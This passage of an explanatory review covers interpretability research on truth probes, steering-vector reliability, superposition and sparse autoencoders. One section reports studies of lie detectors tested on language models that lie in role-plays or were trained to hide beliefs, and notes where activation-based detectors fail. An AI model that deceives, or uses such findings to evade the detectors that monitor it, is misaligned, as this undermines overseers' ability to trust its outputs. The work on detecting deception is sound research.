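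| Statement | Activation | Score along (1, 1) | Score along (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 1) | 2 | 1 |
| Paris is in Spain | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 |
| Paris is not in Spain | (1, −1) | 0 | 1 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 |

The second number indicates whether the statement would be true without "not". In this example, that means whether the city and country belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested that probes might detect this property instead of truth. Like the colour of an Othello disc, it is a product of two other features, but here the product seems to have its own direction in the model.

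In general, the mean difference is 2(t_G + t_P) for ordinary statements and 2(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. The dot product of these two vectors is 4(|t_G|² − |t_P|²), so a mean-difference probe trained on ordinary statements tends to classify negated ones correctly if t_G is longer and backwards if t_P is longer. If they are equally long, the probe can't separate true negated statements from false ones. This fits Marks and Tegmark's finding that, in the 13-billion-parameter model, the truth directions for cities and negated cities were opposite in early layers, perpendicular in later ones and finally aligned.

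At layer 12 of Llama 3 8B, t_G separated true from false statements of both kinds. A random true statement scored higher on t_G than a random false one about 98% of the time. t_G also worked for German translations and for statements joined with "and" or "or", none of which were in the training data. Bürger and colleagues found a similar pair of directions in models from the Gemma, Llama 2 and Mistral families.

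Bürger and colleagues claim only that truth has at least two dimensions. When they removed both directions from the training activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on both ordinary and negated statements about cities failed on other topics. The activations therefore also contain topic-specific signals of truth. Bürger and colleagues did not edit the activations along either direction, so their experiments show that a probe can detect truth in the activations but not whether the model uses these directions.

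### Truth probes on lies and long conversations

Bürger and colleagues also tested their probe on lies that Llama 3 8B produced in role-plays, such as an estate agent hiding a termite problem. On 104 clear-cut replies, the probe was 94% accurate, compared with 79% for ordinary logistic regression. But a model that lies because of a role-play prompt may differ from one that learned in training to hide what it represents as true.

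Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors in both situations. He used prompts that led 31 models to lie, and all four detectors worked better on the more capable models. He also tested 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, which he had verified from their written reasoning. On these, every detector that relied on activations or output probabilities did much worse. A detector that read the models' reasoning still scored 82%, partly because Cooney had chosen models whose hidden beliefs showed up in that reasoning.

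A probe's scores can also reverse within a single conversation. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 27B to distinguish correct from incorrect answers to yes-or-no questions. When they told the model it was "opposite day" and gave a few examples, the probe began to score wrong answers above right ones. The probe might have been tracking which answer was appropriate rather than which was true, so they trained a new one on questions asked both with and without the opposite-day prompt.

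They then inserted ready-made conversations before the questions. In one, the model appeared to make mystical claims about chakras and eventually called itself a god. Afterwards, the new probe still classified general science questions correctly, but it reversed true and false on questions about chakras. The model's own accuracy on the chakra questions also fell from 78% to 0%, while its accuracy on general questions fell only from 99% to 95%.

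The change seems to depend on the role the model is playing. When a script had the model argue for and against its own consciousness, the probe's scores swung back and forth with each turn. Science fiction stories, which were clearly labelled as fiction, had much less effect. A 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3 showed similar reversals, but a 4-billion-parameter version showed little change.

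Lampinen and colleagues took these activations after the model had been given an answer, so the activations can't show that the direction caused the answers to change. In a separate test, they steered the activation just before the answer, along a direction that predicted "yes". With no preceding conversation, this made "yes" more likely, but after the chakra conversation it made "no" more likely. After a conversation about consciousness, the same kind of steering worked as expected. A steering vector tested only on short prompts may therefore fail, or have the opposite effect, later in a conversation.

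### When steering vectors are unreliable

Steering can have the opposite of the intended effect even on short prompts. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering on 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about a model's personality, views and potentially dangerous behaviour. For each set, they computed the mean difference for the target behaviour at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat and added it to the activations for new questions. This made the target behaviour more likely on average, but less likely for about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50%, depending on the behaviour.

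Two geometric measures predicted which behaviours would be easy to steer. One is how closely the differences for individual training examples line up with their average, which is the steering vector. Suppose one behaviour has two examples with differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another has two with differences (2, 6) and (2, −6). Both behaviours get the steering vector (2, 0). Its cosine similarity with the individual differences is 0.89 for the first behaviour and 0.32 for the second, so the second would probably be harder to steer.

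The other measure is how well the activations with and without the behaviour separate along the steering vector. It compares the distance between the two averages with the spread around each, and so measures how well the vector works as a probe. A direction chosen only for its accuracy as a probe may steer badly, but the mean difference tends to steer well when it separates the examples well.

Different vectors can steer a behaviour about equally well, so good steering doesn't identify a unique direction for it. Braun and colleagues computed vectors from the same examples using seven kinds of prompt. All seven kinds steered about equally well, but the cosine similarities between their vectors ranged from 0.07 to 0.86. Random variation in the training examples can't explain these differences, because with 200 or more examples, vectors from the same kind of prompt were almost identical. At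 the last layer, it would be unsurprising for different vectors to steer equally well, since only a vector's dot product with the output direction matters there. Something similar may happen at layer 13.

In his master's thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) attributes the failures to behaviours that a single direction can't approximate well. The evidence fits this explanation but doesn't establish it, because scattered differences could also come from examples that vary in several unrelated ways. The experiments also used only one model and measured its choice between two fixed answers, so it is unclear how well the two measures would predict steering in newer models or in longer text.

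## Superposition: more features than dimensions

Each activation of Llama-3.1-8B holds 4,096 numbers, but a text can have more than 4,096 features. If every feature needed a direction perpendicular to all the others, the model would have room for only 4,096 features per layer. In superposition, a model stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic showed that very small networks learn to do this when each feature is rare. Later work has put limits on how many features can fit and has found that features which often occur together behave differently.

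### Nearly perpendicular directions

A plane has room for two perpendicular directions, and a space of d dimensions has room for d. Many more fit if we allow small overlaps. Suppose we build vectors by flipping a coin for each coordinate and setting it to 1/√d or −1/√d. Each vector has length 1, and the dot product of two of them is an average of d random values of 1 and −1, which mostly cancel out. The probability that this dot product is larger than μ in either direction is at most

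2 exp(−dμ²/2),

a standard bound that Garg and colleagues use. With 4,096 dimensions and μ = 0.1, this is about 2.6 in a billion. A set of 28,000 vectors has about 392 million pairs, so on average fewer than one pair would break the limit, which means that some set of about 28,000 vectors has no such pair. If we allow overlaps of up to 0.2, the number rises above 10¹⁷. Doubling the dimensions squares the number of vectors, so 8,192 dimensions have room for over 700 million with overlaps below 0.1.

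But the overlaps can't all be arbitrarily small. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) cites a 1974 result that the largest overlap among n unit vectors in d dimensions is at least √((n − d)/(d(n − 1))). When n is much larger than d, this minimum is about 1/√d, or 0.016 for d = 4,096. At most d(d + 1)/2 vectors can reach the minimum, or about 8.4 million for the same d.

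Overlap between feature directions causes errors when the network reads a feature by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. The result is the feature's true value plus an error from every other active feature. Suppose every overlap is 0.1 in size and every active feature has the value 1. With three other features active, the error is at most 0.3, so a threshold of 0.5 still separates present from absent. With 100 others active, the error is typically about 1 even if the overlaps have random signs, which is too large for that threshold to work.

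Superposition therefore works best for sparse features, which are absent from most inputs. Many features of text are extremely sparse. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) point out in *Toy Models of Superposition* that language models contain information about several of the paper's authors, whose names presumably make up far less than one in a million tokens.

### The toy model

Elhage and colleagues wanted to know whether training would find such arrangements by itself. They used artificial data in which they knew every feature. Each input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. A feature is absent (0) with probability S, and otherwise has a random value between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, where d is smaller than n, and then tries to recover the original:

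h = Wx and x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Each column of the matrix W is one feature's direction. The same directions serve for writing and reading, b adds one number per feature, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimises

L = Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

averaged over the inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Importance stands in for how much a feature would help a real network with its task.

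When a network has two dimensions for five features of varying importance, the number it stores depends on how sparse the features are. When every feature is always present, the network stores the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and drops the rest. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it stores four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90% it stores all five, in a pentagon. The same network without the ReLU stores only the two most important features, however sparse they are.

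An example with two features in one dimension, with directions 1 and −1, shows why the ReLU matters. If only the first feature is present, with value 1, then h = 1 and the two outputs before the ReLU are 1 and −1. The ReLU turns the erroneous −1 into 0, so the reconstruction is perfect. It is also perfect if only the second feature is present. If both are present with value 1, they cancel, h is 0, and the network recovers neither.

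In general, for an input with a single active feature of value 1, the loss is

Σ Iᵢ(1 − ReLU(|Wᵢ|² + bᵢ))² + Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)²,

where the second sum runs over all pairs of different features. Storing a feature reduces the first sum, and overlap with other features increases the second. But negative overlaps cost nothing, and a negative b can cancel small positive ones. As features become sparser, inputs with two or more active features become so rare that this formula accounts for nearly all of the loss, apart from inputs with no features at all.

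### The sudden change from dropping a feature to storing it

The one-dimensional case also shows when superposition reduces the loss. Suppose each feature is present with probability p = 1 − S, and the first has importance 1 and the second has importance I ≤ 1. If the network drops the second feature, its best output for that feature is the feature's average value, and the loss is I(p/3 − p²/4). If it stores the two features in opposite directions, it makes errors only when both are present, and the loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

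For equally important features, storing both is better when p is below 4/7, or about 57%. If the second feature is only a tenth as important, p must be below 16%. At each threshold, the best direction for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water freezing. They trained ten networks at each of many combinations of sparsity and importance and found regions with similar boundaries.

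The change may be less sudden than this comparison suggests, because the comparison covers only fixed arrangements. Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the one-dimensional case without b for all possible weights, and published the result as a comment on the paper. In part of the range, the best weights shift smoothly from one arrangement to another. He also found a third solution for features that are both common and important, in which they have nearly the same direction and the network can't distinguish them.

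### The pentagon and other shapes

In the pentagon, five unit vectors are spaced 72 degrees apart. Each has a dot product of cos 72° = 0.31 with its two neighbours and cos 144° = −0.81 with the other two. If only feature 1 is present, with value 1, the outputs before the ReLU are 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81 and 0.31. The ReLU sets the negative outputs to zero, but the two neighbouring features still have outputs of 0.31 even though they are absent.

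A negative b can remove this error too. If b is −0.45 and each vector has length 1.20, the active feature's output is 1.45 − 0.45 = 1, and its neighbours' outputs are 0.45 − 0.45 = 0. But a feature with a true value of 0.5 then gets an output of only 0.28. As a compromise, the trained networks have a slightly negative b and vectors slightly longer than 1.

The pentagon fails badly when two features that aren't neighbours are present together. With b = 0 and vectors of length 1, the outputs for features 1 and 3 are each 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, while the output for feature 2, the absent feature between them, is 0.31 + 0.31 = 0.62. Only 2.3% of inputs contain two or more features if each feature is present 5% of the time, but this rises to 81% if each is present half the time.

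To measure how much of the space each feature gets, Elhage and colleagues define the dimensionality of feature i as

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1 and the sum runs over all the features, including i itself. For the pentagon, the sum is 1 + 2×0.31² + 2×0.81² = 2.5, so each feature has a dimensionality of 1/2.5 = 2/5. The five together use exactly the two dimensions available.

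Elhage and colleagues then trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, at many levels of sparsity. The features' dimensionalities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular shape.

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Dimensionality of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
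| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Most of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how mutually repelling electrons arrange themselves on a sphere. The networks fill 30 dimensions by combining many small shapes in perpendicular subspaces. For example, a triangle (2/3 of a dimension per feature) and an opposite pair (1/2 per feature) together store five features in three dimensions. Features in different shapes are perpendicular, so each feature interferes only with the few others in its own shape.

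The shapes distort when features are less uniform. When Elhage and colleagues made one feature of the pentagon more common, the other four moved away from it. The others moved closer as it became rarer, until it was about 2.5 times rarer than the rest. At that point, dropping the rare feature and arranging the other four in two opposite pairs gave a lower loss.

Networks can also compute with features in superposition. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to output the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were common, each neuron responded to only one. As they became sparser, more neurons responded to several unrelated features. Superposition also made the original toy networks over three times more vulnerable to adversarial examples, small changes to an input that cause large errors. An attacker can change one feature's output by slightly adjusting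 many features that overlap with it.

### How many features a layer can store

The toy model shows that superposition happens, but not how far it can go. In February 2026, Garg and colleagues published nearly matching upper and lower limits. They split the linear representation hypothesis into two claims. Linear representation means that the activation is a sum of feature vectors, each multiplied by its feature's value:

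h = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₙaₙ.

Linear accessibility means that each feature also has a probe vector bᵢ whose dot product with h gives zᵢ to within an error ε. This must hold for every input in which at most k of the n features are active, with values between −1 and 1.

If only linear representation is required, d can be as small as a constant times k log(n/k). This is a classic result from compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements. To recover the features, a program considers all the combinations of feature values that would produce h and finds the one with the smallest total absolute value. That search isn't linear, and a single layer of a network can't carry it out.

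If the features must also be linearly accessible, a number of dimensions proportional to k² log n is enough. The proof uses the coin-flip vectors as both feature vectors and probes. If no overlap is larger than ε/k, k active features produce a total error of at most ε. By the bound above, d = 4k² log(n)/ε² is sufficient. For a million features and an error of at most 0.5, 4,096 dimensions are guaranteed to be enough for four active features at once. The guarantee covers the worst case, in which all the errors have the same sign, so the error would often stay within this limit on real inputs with more active features.

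Garg and colleagues also prove that d must be at least a constant times (k²/log k) log(n/k), so no other choice of vectors can do much better. The proof uses the table of dot products between every probe and every feature vector. Its diagonal entries must be close to 1, and its rank (the number of independent rows) is at most d. A table with a low rank and a diagonal near 1 must have some large entries off the diagonal, and so must every sufficiently large part of it. A counting argument then shows that, if d is below the bound, some probe overlaps by more than ε/k with at least 2k other features. At least k of these overlaps have the same sign, so the error exceeds ε when those k features are active together.

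The following table gives the values of the three formulas for a billion features. The real limits are these values multiplied by constants, so only the growth from one row to the next is meaningful.

| Active features (k) | Non-linear reading, sufficient | Linear reading, necessary | Linear reading, sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 184 | 800 | 2,072 |
| 100 | 1,612 | 35,000 | 207,233 |

With ten times as many active features, non-linear reading needs about nine times as many dimensions, while linear reading needs between 44 and 100 times as many. Adding a ReLU and a bias to the probes doesn't change the lower limit. A ReLU can turn small errors into zeros, as in the toy model, but it can't reverse the order of two scores. So if a probe's output is higher whenever its feature is present, the dot product must already have been higher.

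In all three cases, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions, as long as k stays fixed. But k may not stay fixed. If each feature instead appears with a fixed probability, as in the toy model, adding features also increases the number active at once. Elhage and colleagues calculate that the number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions, although the ratio can be very large if the features are sparse. The next layer also has a limited number of neurons, so it can't read an exponential number of features one by one.

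The limits only weakly constrain the angles between features. Garg and colleagues describe an arrangement in which every feature vector includes the same large extra component, which none of the probes respond to. If this component is three times as long as the rest of the vector, any two feature vectors have a cosine similarity of about 0.9, yet the probes still work. Feature vectors have to be nearly perpendicular only if they all have a length close to 1.

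### Features that occur together

Overlap, treated so far as a source of error, can be useful when features occur together, as many do in real text. Suppose "December" and "Christmas" always appear in the same documents, and the network has one dimension for both. If it stores them in opposite directions, they cancel every time. If it stores them in the same direction, each with a length of about 0.71, each word contributes 0.5 to its own output and 0.5 to the other's, so both outputs are 1.

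*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) calls this constructive interference. Without a ReLU, the best network of this kind keeps only the top d principal components, the perpendicular directions along which the data vary most. If the features are so strongly correlated that these components capture all the variation, the overlaps add exactly the difference between each feature's value and its own contribution.

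This arrangement also needs smaller weights. To store n features and filter out the errors with a ReLU, the network needs vectors of length about 1, so their squared lengths sum to about n. With principal components, the sum is only d. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights often used in training, should therefore favour shared directions. Independent features have no such directions, and Liu and colleagues found that weight decay made their toy networks drop the rarer features instead.

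To test this on realistic data, Prieto and colleagues took the 10,000 most common words in a collection of Wikipedia articles, leaving out words such as "the". They recorded which of these words appeared in each block of 20 lines of text, and trained the toy network, including its ReLU, to compress and recover these lists. With 200 dimensions, the words clustered by meaning, in groups such as sports or personal names. With 800 dimensions, the clusters were weaker, but adding weight decay restored them.

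Useful overlap and filtering can work together on a single feature, as they did for the word "Beatles". When the input contained only that word, the network almost completely failed to recover it. In real passages, related words such as the band members' surnames helped, and the network's output explained more than half of the variation in whether "Beatles" was present. The context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the negative b and the ReLU suppressed the false alarm.

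Most words still needed the filtering. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear reading was good enough for only the 522 most frequent words, and another 4,073 could be recovered only with a non-linear reading.

Correlated features tended to be perpendicular in the original toy model, which seems to conflict with these results, but Elhage and colleagues found that the arrangement depended on how much room there was. With two correlated pairs in two dimensions, the members of each pair were perpendicular, but with three pairs they were side by side. When features were also common, each pair merged into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

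The data also differ from those in the original experiments, where correlated features were always present together but had independent values, so one value gave no information about the other. In the word lists, a feature is either present or absent, so a related word gives direct evidence about it. Prieto and colleagues also trained small networks on 12 features whose correlations formed a ring. With fewer than six dimensions, the features formed a circle, with related ones next to each other. With six to ten, they formed opposite pairs, and with 12 they were all perpendicular.

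Feature directions spread as far apart as possible mainly when the features are independent and sparse. When dimensions are scarce and features are correlated, the directions reflect which features occur together. Word embeddings do much the same for a similar reason, since both keep the top eigenvectors of a table of co-occurrences. A high score along the direction for "Beatles" may therefore come partly from "Lennon". The limits that Garg and colleagues derived may also be too strict for real text, because they apply to probes that must work for every combination of k features, including combinations that no one would write.

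### Evidence from real language models

Language models have more output vectors than dimensions. A typical vocabulary has over 50,000 tokens, and the vectors have at most a few thousand dimensions in the models that Liu and colleagues studied, so some overlap is unavoidable. They measured this overlap in four families of models (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia) with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The average squared overlap was roughly proportional to 1/d, as they had predicted. But random vectors have an average squared overlap of exactly 1/d, so this result doesn't show that training arranged the vectors in any special way.

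Liu and colleagues also predicted that a model's loss would be proportional to 1/d, because in a toy network that stores all its features in superposition, the loss comes mainly from squared overlaps, which scale the same way. The toy network's loss followed this pattern for a wide range of feature frequencies. In the real models, the part of the loss that depends on size fell as 1/d^0.91 (± 0.04 in the exponent), so doubling the width cut it by almost half. This is close to the prediction, but wider models usually have more layers too, and Liu and colleagues accept that part of the loss must come from how those layers process the text.

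The toy model also fits earlier observations that many neurons in real networks respond to several unrelated things. In InceptionV1, an image classifier, the share of such neurons grows in later layers, which probably detect rarer features. These observations predate the toy model, so they are weaker evidence for it than a successful prediction would be.

The regular polytopes have much less support. Elhage and colleagues themselves thought there was a good chance that the polytopes were at least partly a quirk of the toy model. In language models, researchers have instead reported clusters of related features and circles of months or days, which fit the account of Prieto and colleagues better. But Prieto and colleagues' evidence comes from networks trained on lists of words, without word order or sentences, so it shows that correlations can produce these shapes, not that they do so in a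 language model.

The storage limits are harder to test, because testing them requires a complete list of a model's features and a count of how many are active at once. Nobody has such a list, although researchers try to recover one from a model's activations using sparse autoencoders, which are covered in the next section.

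## Feature directions found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. It needs no labels, so unlike a probe, it can find features that no researcher has thought of. In 2023 and 2024, Anthropic used this method to extract millions of directions from language models, including one for the Golden Gate Bridge that changed what the model wrote when amplified. Later tests showed that the method can miss the true directions even when they exist, and that partly random autoencoders do almost as well on the usual measures of success.

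### Rewriting an activation as a short sum

The autoencoder first turns an activation x into a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero. Researchers call each entry in this list a latent. The value of latent i is

fᵢ = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ),

where the vector eᵢ reads the latent from the activation and cᵢ sets a threshold. This step is the encoder. The decoder then rebuilds the activation as

x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …,

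where dᵢ is the direction of latent i and b is a fixed vector. Together, the directions form a dictionary. Training minimises

|x − x̂|² + λ Σ fᵢ|dᵢ|,

averaged over many activations. The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalises active latents, and λ sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a two-dimensional activation space has three feature directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). For the activation (2, 0), the dot products with these directions are 2, −1 and −1. The ReLU sets the negative products to zero, leaving twice the first direction, which is (2, 0). With a penalty weight λ of 0.2, the loss is lowest when the first latent is 1.9 instead of 2, and a feature with a value below 0.1 activates no latent. Some newer designs, called TopK, drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents.

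### The one-layer model of 2023

In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a transformer with a single layer of 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions on 8 billion activations and mostly studied one with 4,096.

One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training text but 81% of the tokens on which it was active. Among tokens where the latent's value was above 5, the share was 98%. Setting the latent to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. A second transformer, trained from a different random start, had a closely matching latent (correlation 0.91).

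To find out whether typical latents were this clear, one of the researchers scored how interpretable latents and neurons were without knowing which was which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activity, because many neurons seem to respond to one thing if you look only at their strongest responses. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, and Bricken and colleagues considered anything above 8 quite interpretable. In an automated test, the language model Claude wrote an explanation of each latent and neuron, then used it to predict which next tokens that latent or neuron made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, where random guessing would give 50%.

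### The Golden Gate Bridge

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents on the middle layer of a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on each token. In the largest autoencoder, 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, so about 12 million were active at least once.

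One latent's strongest activations were nearly all on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge, in several languages. The latent also responded to pictures of the bridge, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Some of its weaker activations were on other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. A blog post, *Comments on Anthropic’s Scaling Monosemanticity*, objects that most of the latent's activations are unrelated to the bridge, so naming it after the bridge gives a false sense of security. Templeton and colleagues had argued that the strongest activations matter most because they affect the model's behaviour the most.

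Anthropic researchers fixed a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge at 10 times its highest natural value, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. Anthropic briefly offered the public a version with this latent raised, called Golden Gate Claude. Another latent responded to many kinds of programming error. Raising it made the model report an error in correct code, and setting it to a strongly negative value made the model predict what faulty code would have produced without the bug. Raising a latent for addition made the model give 3 as the output of a program that multiplies 1 by 2.

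### What the method assumes

A sparse autoencoder can't show whether activations are sums of directions, because its output is always such a sum. It would also split a concept laid out in a circle into several directions. The survey by Lee and colleagues lists *Scaling Monosemanticity* twice, once as evidence for the linear representation hypothesis and once among the studies that assume it.

It seems fair to treat the decomposition as an assumption and the steering results as evidence, because the autoencoder is trained only to rebuild one layer's activations and is not rewarded for finding directions that change the model's output in a sensible way. The results therefore support the weak form of the hypothesis for the features that Anthropic tested. But steering the bridge direction at ten times its natural maximum reveals little about what it does at ordinary values. Setting a latent to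 zero, as Bricken and colleagues did for Arabic, is a better test of normal use.

### Splitting and clusters

The features that an autoencoder finds depend on the size of its dictionary. In the one-layer model, a dictionary of 512 directions had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer files as letters and digits. A dictionary of 4,096 had three, and a dictionary of 16,384 had many more. Of the three, one responded more to letters and another more to digits. The third seemed to follow no pattern until Bricken and colleagues decoded its examples and found ordinary text. In Claude 3 Sonnet, a single "San Francisco" latent became two in the next larger dictionary and eleven in the largest.

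Bricken and colleagues suggest that the model has a fixed set of true features in tight groups, and that a small dictionary summarizes each group. If so, latents should stop splitting once the dictionary is large enough. If a concept instead varies continuously, a larger dictionary could always divide it further. Latents can also merge from one dictionary to the next, so the splits don't form a strict tree.

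Sparse autoencoders need large dictionaries to give rare concepts their own latents. Templeton and colleagues estimate that a concept mentioned once in a billion tokens gets one only when about a billion latents are in use. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but the largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of them. The missing boroughs may still be represented by combinations of latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

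Latents with related meanings have similar directions. The latents closest to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge include those for Alcatraz and the Presidio, a park in San Francisco. Latents for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist attractions in other regions, such as the Isle of Skye, are further still. Bricken and colleagues think this happens partly because related features lead to similar predictions. For example, several latents for full stops in different contexts would all make a capital letter more likely. This fits the finding of Prieto and colleagues that correlated features share directions.

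Feature directions may also be made up of components. Bussmann and colleagues trained a second autoencoder on the dictionary of a first, and it split an "Einstein" latent into components such as "German", "physicist" and "starts with E". If many latents are sums of shared components, two pairs of latents that differ in the same component should form a parallelogram, as "king" and "queen" do with "man" and "woman". The dictionary's directions would then not be the basic units of the representation.

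### Absorption

A more serious problem arises when one feature always implies another. Suppose "starts with S" has the direction (1, 0) and "is the word *short*" has the direction (0, 1), so the activation for *short* is (1, 1). With one latent for each feature, the penalty for this word is 2λ. A single latent with the direction (1, 1) reconstructs the activation equally well with a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "starts with S" latent that is active for other S words but not for *short*.

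Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this effect and reproduced it with four artificial features in perpendicular directions. When the features appeared independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature appeared only together with a second, the first feature's latent absorbed the second's direction. The failure came from the method, since the artificial features were linear and sparse, as it assumes.

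At layer 3 of Google's Gemma 2 2B, Chanin and colleagues found that a sparse autoencoder's main "starts with S" latent was inactive for the word "short", while a latent for that specific word was active. The "short" latent's direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.12 with a linear probe for "starts with S", about a fifth of the main latent's. But the "short" latent was about five times as active as the main latent is when it is active, so it added a similar amount along the probe's direction. When the researchers removed the component along that direction from the "short" latent, the latent no longer had a significant effect on the model's ability to name the word's first letter. The model seems to use a direction for "starts with S", which the probe found and the autoencoder divided between latents.

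Absorption occurred in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and was more common in larger and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the main latents are completely inactive. *SAEBench* (2025), a set of tests for comparing autoencoders, adds a measure of partial absorption.

Absorption could also create some of the clusters. In the example above, if the latents for "sharp" and "short" had both absorbed "starts with S", their cosine similarity would be 0.5, even if the two words had nothing else in common. But with a shared component as small as 0.12, the similarity would be only about 0.014, so first letters can't explain much of the clustering in Gemma.

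### What the autoencoder leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variation in the activations. For the one-layer model, Bricken and colleagues measured how much worse the model's predictions became when they replaced the real activations with the dictionary's reconstructions. The main dictionary preserved 79% of the neuron layer's benefit to prediction, and the largest preserved 94.5%. They warn that a long tail of rare features may account for the rest, so each further percentage point could require many more latents.

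The part of the activations that a sparse autoencoder fails to reconstruct may also include structure that no dictionary of this kind can capture. Chanin and colleagues cite a finding by Engels and colleagues that some of this error can't be broken down linearly. An autoencoder can also reconstruct activations well from the wrong directions, so a high reconstruction score doesn't show that it has found the right ones.

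*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested autoencoders on artificial 100-number activations, each a sum of about 20 out of 3,200 known feature directions. When all the features were equally common, one popular design explained about 67% of the variation in the activations but closely matched only 3 of the directions. A TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of the 3,200. When some features were much rarer than others, as in real text, TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three designs recovered 7 to 9%, mainly those for the most common features.

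This test is hard because about 20 features are active in only 100 dimensions, so thresholding simple dot products at 0.5 would wrongly mark several hundred absent features as present. A real network whose features must be linearly readable would probably have fewer active at once or more dimensions. Still, TopK's success with equally common features shows that the directions could be found.

### Random networks and random directions

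In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) compared latents from trained Pythia models of 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters with latents from versions whose weights were random. A language model wrote an explanation of each latent, and they scored how well the explanation identified the tokens on which the latent was active. The scores were often similar for trained and random models, especially large ones, so a high score alone doesn't show that a latent reflects something the model learned.

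The text itself may be the reason. Most words are rare, and a random network could preserve this sparse structure well enough for an autoencoder to find latents for single words. Such latents are easy to explain but reveal nothing about what the model has learned. One difference was that latents became less tied to single words in the later layers of trained models, but not in those of random models. Bricken and colleagues had seen something similar when they shuffled the weights of their one-layer model, where many latents responded to a single token and the others made little sense.

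Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained model, this time Gemma 2 2B at layer 12, and randomised part of the autoencoder. One baseline fixed the directions at random values, and another did the same to the encoder. In a third, "soft" baseline, each direction could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. They report these scores.

| Measure | Fully trained | Partly random |
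|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Reading known concepts from a few latents | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing facts | 0.72 | 0.73 |

The soft baseline did nearly as well as full training in both reconstruction and interpretability, but its directions can still be partly aligned with real features. A direction made of 0.8 times its starting point plus 0.6 times a perpendicular feature direction satisfies the rule, and its cosine similarity with the feature is 0.6, compared with about 0.02 for a random direction. The usual tests therefore can't distinguish accurate directions from rough ones. This is a serious weakness, but it doesn't mean that training finds nothing.

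### Simpler methods and the position in 2026

Ordinary probes detect a known feature better than sparse autoencoder latents do. In tests by Chanin and colleagues, no autoencoder latent matched logistic regression at identifying first letters, and the main "starts with S" latent had an F1 score (a combined measure of false alarms and misses, with a maximum of 1) of 0.81. Korznikov and colleagues cite other negative results from 2025. Kantamneni and colleagues found that autoencoders generalised poorly across tasks, and separate studies by Wu and colleagues and Smith and colleagues found that they underperformed in practical applications.

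The best argument for using sparse autoencoders is that, unlike probes, they don't need labelled examples. Bricken and colleagues point out that nobody would have thought to look for a feature that separates base64 strings containing text from other base64 strings. This is a good reason to explore with autoencoders, then check the most interesting latents with a probe and an intervention.

In the abstract of a version of *Scaling Monosemanticity* released in May 2026, Anthropic describes its set of features as incomplete and acknowledges that rigorous methods are lacking for checking whether the features faithfully capture the model's computations. Other researchers are changing the design of sparse autoencoders. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) replaces single directions with subspaces of several dimensions, and tests for feature absorption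 using families of related concepts as well as first letters.

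## Months, years and places: circles, curves and maps

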